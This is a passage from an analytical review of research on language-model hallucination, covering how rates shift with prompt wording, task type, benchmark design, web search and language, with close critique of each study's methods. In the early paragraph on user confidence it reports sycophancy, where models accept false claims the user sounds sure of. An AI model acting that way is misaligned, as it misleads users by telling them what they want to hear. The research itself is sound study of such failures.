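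Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how confident the user sounded about a false or controversial claim, from tentative phrases such as "Could it be true that" to the most confident, such as "I firmly believe that". Ten of the 17 models were significantly worse at rejecting claims that the user seemed sure of, by up to 15%. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy. Dora notes that the largest models from Anthropic and Meta resisted it, so it isn't inevitable. The result fits Dasu and colleagues' finding about requests that sound settled, and is stronger evidence because each claim appeared at every level of confidence.

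Leaving something out of a request can also lead to fabrication. In another part of the benchmark, models had to call software tools on a user's behalf. If a tool needs someone's age and the user gives only a name, the model should ask for the age. Models often invented the missing value instead. Omitting information reduced accuracy more than any other change Le Jeune and colleagues made to these requests.

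*Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests how three small models that can process images respond to increasing pressure to answer. Each of the 600 artificial images lacks the detail in question, such as a readable name on a badge. The mildest prompt asks whether the name is visible, the next asks the model to try to transcribe it, and the harshest forbids it to refuse. According to human annotators, fabrication rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. Under further pressure, each model's rate fell at least once instead of rising steadily. The sharp initial rise may have little to do with tone, because the first prompt asks for a yes or no and the second asks for a name. The harshest prompt about clocks asks for the "name" on the clock instead of the time, apparently by mistake.

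### One fact or five

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested whether models are less accurate when asked for several facts at once. They chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed in their categories and half among the least. For each article, a model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered the short questions one at a time and the long question in a single reply.

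All but the two smallest models were more accurate when the questions came separately. For almost every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and every model had more facts wrong in both than right in both. About a quarter of the facts were right in one format and wrong in the other. A benchmark of short questions could therefore overstate how reliably a model states the same facts in a longer text.

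Accuracy also fell steadily within the long answers, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues think that handling several requests at once makes it harder for a model to retrieve each fact. This may be right, but the order of the questions could also matter. If the model that wrote the questions tended to start with the most basic fact about a subject, the first question would be easier in any format.

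They also report "momentum". After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones it was correct only 24% of the time. They conclude that errors lead to more errors. However, the same pattern would appear if models were simply more accurate on some subjects than others. Suppose a model gets 60% of facts right on half the subjects and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects the next. After four correct answers, the subject is almost certainly from the first half, so the next answer has about a 60% chance of being right. After three wrong answers, the subject is probably from the second half, and the chance is 24%. These results, based on invented accuracy rates, are close to the published ones without any momentum. Such differences in accuracy are likely, since half the articles were popular and half obscure.

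### Close variants and repeated runs

Most of these experiments used small models or models from 2025. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models, including the strongest from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its benchmark has 136 families of four closely related prompts, all easy for people. It counts all errors, not just hallucinations, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image.

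Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. This is 1 if all six are correct, one third if five are, and one fifteenth if four are. Multiplying the values for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. A single wrong answer among a family's 24 therefore reduces its score from 1 to one third.

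| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

On average, about half of the drop came from prompts that a model answered correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, with no change in wording. Any comparison of two wordings has to allow for this variation, because a model that changes its answer after a question is rephrased might also have changed it if the user had repeated the original question.

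The other half came from prompts that a model failed every time, and here the details of a prompt do seem to matter. When one of the top 12 models failed any prompt in a family, it usually failed only one of the four and answered the others correctly on every run. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers across the other three prompts combined.

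But the variants are not paraphrases, because Kelly and colleagues renamed things, reordered clauses or changed the layout of a picture, and the correct answer could change too. A variant may be harder because, for example, a key in the picture is partly hidden, rather than because of its wording. They also kept only prompts that at least one model had failed during development, so the results exaggerate how inconsistent models are on easy questions in general.

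One kind of error does depend directly on the wording of the question. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model missed a detail that made the question different, and either solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Kalai and colleagues use a similar puzzle, the riddle about feathers and lead, as an example of an unfamiliar question. The open-weight models that Dasu and colleagues tested hallucinated on only 5% of altered versions of classic programming exercises.

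### Which effects have experimental support

The evidence that wording changes the rate is best where researchers asked about the same fact or claim in more than one way.

| Difference in the request | Reported effect | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer requested | Up to 20% worse; significant for 11 of 17 models | Experiment on the same questions |
| User sounds sure of a false claim | Up to 15% worse; significant for 10 of 17 models | Experiment on the same claims |
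| Five facts requested at once | Lower accuracy in 14 of 16 models | Experiment on the same facts |
| New instructions, known fact | 4–14% of answers become wrong | Experiment on the same questions, but with fewer worked examples |
| Documentation frame instead of a question | 21 points more hallucination | Near-random assignment, but to different requests |
| Invented npm package instead of a misspelled name | 94% fabricated instead of 14% | Comparison of different requests |
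| Vague question | 20–21 points more likely to be risky | Correlation, adjusted for other features |
| Answerable question | Odds of a riskier category about a third as high | Correlation |

The correlation between vague questions and hallucination is the most useful one to test, because users can make their questions more specific. Researchers could add the missing details to a sample of vague questions without changing the correct answers, then measure how much the hallucination rate falls. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to advise people to ask specific questions, but not to promise them a 20-point improvement.

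In the results from Simhi and colleagues, Llama made slightly more errors than Mistral on known TriviaQA facts with the realistic instructions (5.2% against 4.9%), but fewer with the persona instructions (4.9% against 5.9%). If a benchmark uses only one wording, that choice may therefore determine which of two models ranks higher when they are about a point apart.

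## How rates differ from task to task

Changing the task can affect a hallucination rate much more than rewording a request can. The table below gives published results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, on four kinds of task. Fan and colleagues report the figures for LongFact and for SimpleQA with web search, and they produced the HalluHard figures themselves. The figure for summaries comes from Vectara, and the GPT-5-mini result comes from Kalai and colleagues.

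| Task | Benchmark | Model | Web search | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on well-documented topics | LongFact | GPT-5 family | No | About 1% of claims |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | GPT-5 thinking | Yes | At most 5% of questions |
| Short factual questions | SimpleQA | GPT-5-mini | No | 21% of questions |
| Summaries of supplied articles | Vectara's leaderboard | GPT-5 | Not needed | Over 10% of summaries |
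| Conversations on specialist topics | HalluHard | GPT-5 thinking | No | 65%, averaged over four fields |
| Conversations on specialist topics | HalluHard | GPT-5 | No | 72%, averaged over four fields |

Some of the spread arises because some rates count false claims and others count answers that contain at least one. If a summary makes ten claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, about 10% of summaries will contain a false claim. GPT-5's results on LongFact and on Vectara's articles may therefore be closer than they look. This difference in units can't explain the high rates on HalluHard. GPT-5 thinking hallucinated in 47% of its claims in law, its lowest rate among the three fields that Fan and colleagues score by claim. At that rate, and under the same assumption of independence, about 96% of answers with five claims would contain a hallucination, so counting answers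 instead of claims would widen the gap.

SimpleQA and LongFact are now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, at least under some conditions. GPT-5 thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, and an older OpenAI search model reaches 90%. About 3% of the benchmark's questions or answers are thought to be faulty, so a perfect model would score around 97%. The web covers LongFact's topics extensively, so they are presumably easy even for models answering from memory. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to stay hard when models can search.

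HALoGEN, an earlier benchmark released by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in 2025, covers nine domains, including programming, summarisation and scientific references. Fan and colleagues report that larger models in HALoGEN generally hallucinated less than smaller ones when the task called for an answer, but not reliably when the right response was to refuse. Greater factual knowledge helps a model answer, but does not necessarily help it identify requests that have no good answer. The models tested are now several generations old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

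### Summaries of a supplied text

To test summarisation, Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise, factual summary. The model may use only the article, must not infer anything, and has to keep the summary to a fifth of the article's length. Vectara's detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate, so a model could lower its rate by declining the difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes each model's answer rate, and its main chart leaves out models that summarised less than 95% of the articles.

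In late 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, because the top models' rates had become too similar to tell apart. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover ten fields, including law, medicine and finance. Vectara classifies about half of them as highly complex, including a passage from a technical manual on how the voltages at a chip's pins determine its boot sequence.

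Hallucination rates on the new articles were much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Vectara revised its instructions at the same time, so the new articles may not explain the whole increase.

Rates also rise with the length and complexity of the article. Length may have this effect partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims that could be unsupported. Dividing the number of unsupported claims by the total number of claims would show how much of the effect remains after accounting for this.

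Fan and colleagues argue that tests of this kind also measure how well a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text, which may explain why a small model came first. A more capable model may know more about the subject and be more inclined to draw a connection that the article doesn't make. Adding such a connection would be a fault in a summary, but it would be weak evidence of whether the model invents facts when it answers from memory.

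Vectara has a commercial interest in these results because it sells software to detect and correct hallucinations. It built the leaderboard because many of its customers consider hallucinations a critical problem, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It also keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts.

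### The design of HalluHard

HalluHard, from February 2026, has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. A language model wrote 50 more in the style of past California bar exams. One question concerns a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse, who had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to say whether a witness may testify about this statement. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published in 2023 or earlier, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. It also wrote exam-style questions from medical guidelines, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The programming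 questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. The model being tested has to cite a source for each factual claim, and the judge checks it. In programming, where citations are rare, the judge looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist.

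To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the three fields with citations. With three turns and up to five claims per answer, each of those rates is based on at most 1,500 claims. Programming rates are based on 600 responses. Claims from the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, so the margin of error is larger than it would be for 1,500 independent claims. Results for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, give some idea of its size. Fan and colleagues ran the model at three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Its rate in law was 64.6%, 67.7% and 69.4%, though its average over all four fields stayed between 77.1% and 77.5%.

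### Rates by field

The table gives hallucination rates for some of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of all, and GPT-5-nano had the highest, at 85.1%.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% |
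| GPT-5.2 thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without thinking | 75.8% | 56.4% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 67.8% |

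Without search, every configuration had a hallucination rate above 72% in both research and medicine, and every model had a lower rate in law. This may be because a legal answer can often rest on a well-known rule that many websites explain, while the details of a guideline or a paper may appear in only one document. But the fields also differ in how hard the questions are and how easily the judge can find the sources. The rates for programming can't be compared with the others, since they count responses.

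Differences between programming languages are easier to interpret because the unit and the judge stay the same. GPT-5 hallucinated in 29% of its responses about Python, the most widely used of the four languages, and in 62% to 63% of those about Elixir and Scala. Fifteen of the 17 configurations hallucinated least in Python, although Fan and colleagues say that all models did. GPT-5.2 thinking did slightly better in R, and Gemini 3 Pro did equally well in both. This pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' prediction that models make more errors about facts that appear rarely in the training text, although the tasks in each language may also differ in difficulty.

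Larger models generally hallucinated less. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and Anthropic's three models followed the same order. The exception was medicine, where GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 were level at about 93%. These results match HALoGEN, where larger models did better on tasks that call for an answer, as all of HalluHard's main questions do.

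Fan and colleagues ran another experiment with 350 short questions, some about obscure things and some about invented ones. For art and research, they used the same question templates for both kinds. For example, they asked about *Surface 6*, a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and about *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, which doesn't exist. Models tended to abstain when the work or paper was invented, but to give false answers when it was real and obscure. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right. The experiment included no famous works or papers for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much obscurity itself raises the rate. Models also don't always recognise invented things. Those that Dasu and colleagues tested often wrote code for nonexistent packages.

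### Later turns of a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, since a model processes the whole conversation before each answer. They measured what share of the incorrect references in the first answer to a research question reappeared later. It ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without thinking.

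Most incorrect references therefore didn't recur, so repetition is unlikely to explain the whole rise. An early error could still mislead a model in other ways. But the follow-up questions also differ from the opening ones. In law, for instance, the model that writes them has instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and a specific question about precedents may be harder to answer with accurate citations than a general one.

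In programming, the rate fell over the three turns, which suggests that the questions do matter. Fan and colleagues think it fell because conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function. If they are right, more demanding questions could raise the rate in law. Researchers could separate the two explanations by correcting the errors in the first answer, asking the same follow-up question, and checking whether the hallucination rate falls.

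### What web search changes

Web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate on HalluHard from 60.0% to 30.2%, and GPT-5.2 thinking's from 53.8% to 38.2%. Most of the improvement was in research and medicine, where Claude's rates fell by about 55 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by about 24. The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law and by 3.3 points for Claude in programming. Search had no clear benefit in those two cases, but neither increase is good evidence that it did harm, because GLM-4.7's rate in law varied by almost five points between runs.

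A claim can fail on HalluHard because its source doesn't exist, the citation has the wrong details, or the source is real but doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give an example of the last kind, in which a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

For research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the cited source was not real. Subtracting that rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

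| Model | Reference failed | Real source, no support | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

With search, both GPT-5.2 and Claude nearly stopped citing sources that don't exist. Search also halved the share of Claude's claims that misrepresent a real source. For GPT-5.2 that share barely changed, so almost all of its improvement came from citing fewer nonexistent sources. Misrepresentations of a real source are arguably harder for a reader to catch, because the link works and the paper is on the right subject.

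Fan and colleagues offer two reasons why research questions stay hard. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 also cited more research papers, whereas Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Claude may therefore have done better partly because it made claims that were easier to support. Encyclopedic sources may be enough for someone who wants a general explanation, but not for a researcher who needs the original paper.

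On SimpleQA, a model with a search engine can usually find a single short fact in one place and copy it. For a long answer on HalluHard, it has to find a source for each claim, read enough of it, and avoid adding anything the sources don't support. The near-perfect results on SimpleQA are therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a long answer with citations.

### Separating the causes

The four benchmarks differ in several ways, so the gap between any two of their rates can't be attributed to the task alone.

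| Benchmark | Topics | Answers | Unit | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Well documented | Long | Claim | Language model that reads search snippets |
| SimpleQA | Varied | One short fact | Question | Language model with a reference answer |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Ten fields, with the text supplied | Summary | Summary | Purpose-built detection model |
| HalluHard | Specialist | Long, with citations, over three turns | Claim, or response in programming | Language model that opens the sources |

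LongFact and HalluHard are the most alike, since both use long answers and count claims, yet GPT-5 thinking's rate is about 1% on LongFact and 65% on HalluHard. The judging software probably explains little of this gap, because on a sample of HalluHard claims, LongFact's judge agreed with human annotators almost as often as HalluHard's own judge did. The rule that the judge applies could matter far more. On LongFact a claim passes if search results support it, while on HalluHard the source that the model named has to support it, so a model without search has to remember both the fact and its source. Scoring HalluHard's answers without regard to their citations would show how much of the 65% consists of false statements about the world.

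The best evidence about causes comes from tests that change one setting of the same model. Comparing HalluHard rates with and without search is one such test, although a model writes different answers when it can search, so the judge isn't checking the same claims. The same applies to tests that vary how much a model reasons before it answers. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium effort and 25.7% with high effort. Reasoning lowered the rate at every effort level, but the rate was higher with medium effort than with low effort.

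Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in law stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels of effort, but its answers contained more claims with citations when it reasoned more. At low effort, the judge checked 1,184 claims, of which about 547 were hallucinated. At high effort, it checked 1,454, of which about 651 were. A lawyer who used the high setting would therefore have to correct more false or unsupported claims, although the rate was slightly lower. Reasoning made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.2's average rate and seems to have raised its rate in programming from 67.8% to 74.6%.

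Comparisons across fields, conversation turns, or short and long articles also involve different questions or texts. They help predict where a model will do badly, but they don't establish why.

### Whether rankings carry over

Within HalluHard, the best model on one task is usually also the best on another, which matters to users who can't find a test of their own task. The next table compares how the 15 configurations without search rank in each pair of fields, using Spearman's rank correlation calculated from the published rates. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

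| | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Research | – | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Medicine | – | – | 0.72 |

The correlations are lowest for programming, which uses a different unit and involves a different kind of hallucination. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking was ninth in law but last in programming. All these correlations probably overstate how well rankings carry over between tasks in general. The 15 configurations include both very weak and strong models, which makes a similar order across tasks more likely, and several are versions of the same model.

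Rankings can differ greatly between benchmarks. On Vectara's leaderboard, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a rate not far above the leading model's 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had rates above 10%. On HalluHard, DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than all three, with or without thinking. A company that chose DeepSeek-V3.2 for its faithful summaries could therefore be disappointed if employees then used it to answer legal or medical questions from memory.

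Google's FACTS benchmark includes separate tests of answering from a supplied text, from memory and with web search. The table gives the accuracies reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, alongside the HalluHard hallucination rates without search, where lower is better.

| Model | Supplied text | Memory | Web search | HalluHard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
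| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 64.8% with thinking, 71.8% without |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 60.0% |

Claude came last on all three FACTS tests but had the lowest rate on HalluHard, by a narrow margin. Of the three pairs of models, only Gemini and GPT-5 are in the same order on HalluHard as on the memory test. Three models are too few for a correlation to mean much, but the scoring of abstentions could explain the reversal. The FACTS scores are accuracies, which treat an abstention like a wrong answer, and Claude abstained much more often than Gemini on AA-Omniscience. HalluHard counts only the claims that a model makes, so it does not penalize abstentions.

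The gap between models also depends on the task. Gemini led Claude by 46 points on questions answered from memory, but by only 11 with web search and 7 with a supplied text. Hacks/Hackers concludes that search makes all the models more accurate. That may well be true, but the scores don't measure the effect of search on the same questions, because the memory test consists of short factual questions and the search test requires models to find and combine information.

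## Language comparisons made with trained detectors

A model may also hallucinate more in some languages than in others. Checking this by hand is expensive, because annotators have to know the language and compare every answer with a source. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) spent $4,581 on human labels for five languages. They trained a detector to cover 30 languages.

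Obaid ul Islam and colleagues' detector takes a Wikipedia text and a model's answer, and marks each token of the answer as hallucinated or not. The researchers started with about 30,000 English examples in which a language model had inserted and labelled errors. They machine-translated these into all 30 languages and trained Llama 3 8B on the result. A single detector trained on all the languages did better than detectors trained on one language each. Measured against human labels, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about seven points higher in German and Arabic.

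### From flagged tokens to a rate

Any detector misses some hallucinations and flags some sound text, and it may do so more in one language than in another. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues therefore correct the count separately for each language:

rate = (P × H) / (R × N)

H is the number of tokens the detector flagged, N is the total number of tokens, and P and R are the detector's precision and recall in that language. P × H estimates how many of the flagged tokens are hallucinated. Dividing by R accounts for the hallucinated tokens the detector missed.

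Suppose the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens in German and 1,000 of 10,000 in Arabic. Against human labels, its precision in German is 58.19% and its recall is 74.06%. About 582 of the flagged German tokens are then real hallucinations, and dividing by recall to account for those it missed gives an estimated total of 786, or a rate of 7.9%. In Arabic, precision is 73.98% and recall is 53.40%, so the same calculation gives 1,385 tokens, or 13.9%. The estimated rate for Arabic is about 1.8 times the rate for German, even though the detector flagged the same number of tokens in each.

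The corrected rate depends on the test data used to measure the detector's precision and recall. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers and insert errors into them in every language, and used GPT-4's record of those errors as synthetic labels. In five languages, people also labelled the same texts. The table gives the corrected rate when the detector flags 10% of tokens, calculated from the published precision and recall.

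| Language | Corrected rate, human labels | Corrected rate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| German | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| Russian | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Turkish | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| Chinese | 13.1% | 12.1% |
| Arabic | 13.9% | 12.5% |

With synthetic labels, the five rates are within about two percentage points of each other. With human labels, they differ by up to six.

Another weakness of the formula is that precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the test. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If 30% of the test tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 86%. In real answers with a true rate of 2%, it would flag 6.3% of tokens, and the formula would give an estimate of 7.7%. With a true rate of 8%, the estimate would be 12.5%. A fourfold difference between two languages would therefore appear to be only 1.6-fold. The correction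 in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* would recover both true rates, because it uses specificity, the share of sound tokens that the detector passes, instead of precision. The test answers were deliberately filled with errors using GPT-4, so hallucinations are probably more common in them than in ordinary answers, and the formula may be understating real differences between languages.

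### The 30-language estimate

To estimate rates in realistic use, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in the 30 languages. Eleven open models from six families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, wrote free-form answers. Averaged over all languages, the models' hallucination rates ranged from about 7% to 12% of tokens. Smaller models generally had higher rates, though the larger Gemma model had a higher rate than the smaller one.

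Rates ranged from 5.8% in Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, to 16.8% in Hebrew. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more hallucinated tokens in total, but answer length had almost no correlation with the rate (r = −0.05).

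The gap between Hebrew and Sindhi comes mostly from the correction. The detector's recall on synthetic labels was 33% in Hebrew, so the formula multiplies the flagged share by about 2.5, compared with about 1.2 in Sindhi. The published rates imply that the detector flagged roughly 6.7% of tokens in Hebrew and 4.9% in Sindhi before correction. The large correction may be justified if the detector does miss two thirds of the hallucinations in Hebrew. But nobody labelled Hebrew answers by hand, and because the recall is so low, a modest error in it would change the corrected rate by several points.

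Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also report that models supporting more languages hallucinated more, with a correlation of 0.88. The reported p-value of 0.049 implies that this correlation rests on only five data points, which makes it much weaker evidence than it sounds. One of the model families, Gemma, officially supports only English and had the lowest hallucination rates.

### How far to trust the labels

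The detector did much worse on human labels than on synthetic ones. Its F1 score fell from 89.5 to 65.0 in German, from 82.5 to 61.6 in Arabic and from 69.7 to 58.7 in Chinese. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues expected a fall because the synthetic test resembles the training data, in which GPT-4 also generated the errors. The errors that people labelled were also inserted on purpose by GPT-4, so neither test measures how well the detector finds errors that models make by themselves.

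Annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels more than with each other, probably partly because of how they were selected, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that GPT-4 labels hallucinations well. Candidates first labelled ten samples, and only those who reached 40% agreement with GPT-4's labels could join the study. Five people then labelled the same 50 texts in each language, and for those texts the researchers kept the labels of whoever agreed most with GPT-4. This second step brought the final human labels closer to GPT-4's, though it didn't affect the agreement between annotators. The fall in the detector's scores might have been larger without it.

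The annotators also rated how likely each error was to fool a reader. They rated 40.5% of the errors as likely or very likely to do so, 13% as neutral, and 46.5% as unlikely or very unlikely. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues describe more than half of the errors as convincing, but this includes the neutral ones. Errors that are easy to spot may make the detector's recall look better than it would be on real answers.

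The estimates for the other 25 languages depend entirely on synthetic labels. To defend this, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues estimated hallucination rates with both synthetic and human labels for three models in the five languages with human annotations. The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.83. However, both are calculated from the same flagged tokens, whose share varies about fourfold between the 15 combinations of model and language. Switching to human labels changes the multiplier applied to that share by at most a quarter. The two sets would therefore correlate strongly even if the synthetic labels were a poor guide to the differences between languages.

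Individual comparisons between languages can change considerably with the type of label. Llama 3 8B had a hallucination rate of 11.8% in both Turkish and Russian with synthetic labels, but 13.2% in Turkish and 10.0% in Russian with human labels. The rates varied between the five runs, with standard deviations of 6 and 8 points on synthetic labels, so even the human-label rates are weak evidence of a difference between the two languages.

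Researchers can collect real errors instead of inserting them. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, had 24 models answer questions in 14 languages from memory, and GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages by comparing each answer with a Wikipedia text. The labelling cost about $535. Three people then checked 100 of the English samples. Their labels matched GPT-4o's about as closely as they matched each other's, slightly better by one measure of overlap and slightly worse by another. The other 13 languages had no such check, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o labels Farsi or Basque as well as it labels English.

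### Studies that found a gap

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) found clear differences between languages. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in the passage. It therefore tests faithfulness to a supplied text, while the 30-language study tests knowledge. For each language, GPT-5-mini turned correct answers into false ones by changing facts, dates or numbers, mostly in subtle ways. Thoresen and Smart trained a small detector on 4,000 correct answers and their false versions, then ran it on the answers of five models.

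The table gives the share of answers with at least one flagged token, followed by the share of all tokens flagged.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% / 3% | 17% / 9% | 52% / 17% | 60% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% / 1% | 4% / 3% | 12% / 8% | 26% / 17% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% / 2% | 6% / 5% | 13% / 8% | 27% / 20% |
| Cogito-Qwen 32B | 1% / 1% | 6% / 5% | 9% / 7% | 18% / 18% |
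| Cogito-Llama 70B | 3% / 2% | 6% / 5% | 8% / 7% | 19% / 15% |

Every model had its lowest rate in English, followed by German, Danish and Icelandic, whether measured by answers or by tokens. These rates are not corrected for the detector's precision or recall. Thoresen and Smart publish detector scores only for Danish and German, where the detector did about equally well on GPT-5-mini's errors. They acknowledge that false positives may inflate the rates, particularly in languages with less text.

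Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, also found a gap, using a prompted model as the judge instead of a trained detector. They asked six open models for biographies of the same 485 well-known people in 19 languages and scored the answers with FActScore, which uses a language model to split a text into atomic claims and check each against Wikipedia. The score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, with a penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims. An earlier extension of the method, *Multi-FAct* (2024), covered nine languages and two OpenAI models.

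Chataigner and colleagues used three setups. The prompt was in either English or the language of the answer, and the judge checked the answer against either English Wikipedia or the Wikipedia in the answer's language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl.

| Languages | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, own Wikipedia | English prompt, English Wikipedia |
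|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 70.3% | 73.7% |
| High-resource | 69.3% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Medium-resource | 61.3% | 47.8% | 64.7% |
| Low-resource | 47.6% | 44.4% | 56.9% |

The order of the groups is the same in all three setups. For low-resource languages, prompting in English raised the score by about nine points, even though the answer still had to be in the low-resource language. This suggests that models store some facts that they don't retrieve when the question is in a low-resource language. However, Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong language, and the discarded answers differed between setups.

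### Why the results differ

The three studies have few languages in common. German is the only language in both the 30-language study and MultiWikiQHalluA. The 30 languages don't include English, which did best in both of the other studies, or Bengali, Tamil, Swahili and Javanese, four of the five languages in Chataigner and colleagues' low-resource group. The fifth, Malay, is in both studies, but Chataigner and colleagues obtained few usable answers in it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues wanted a more varied set, but found that even GPT-4 and Gemini wrote too badly in languages such as Amharic, Hausa and Tamil to produce test data. Their finding that the hallucination rate doesn't depend on the amount of digital text in a language therefore applies only to languages that GPT-4 could write reasonably well.

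Translating existing data is one way to include such languages, but someone still has to check the translations. In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate a detector's test questions and answers into French, Bangla and Amharic. They could read the Bangla, but they checked samples of the French and Amharic by translating them back into English. Back-translation can reveal a changed meaning, but it might not reveal text that a native speaker would find unnatural.

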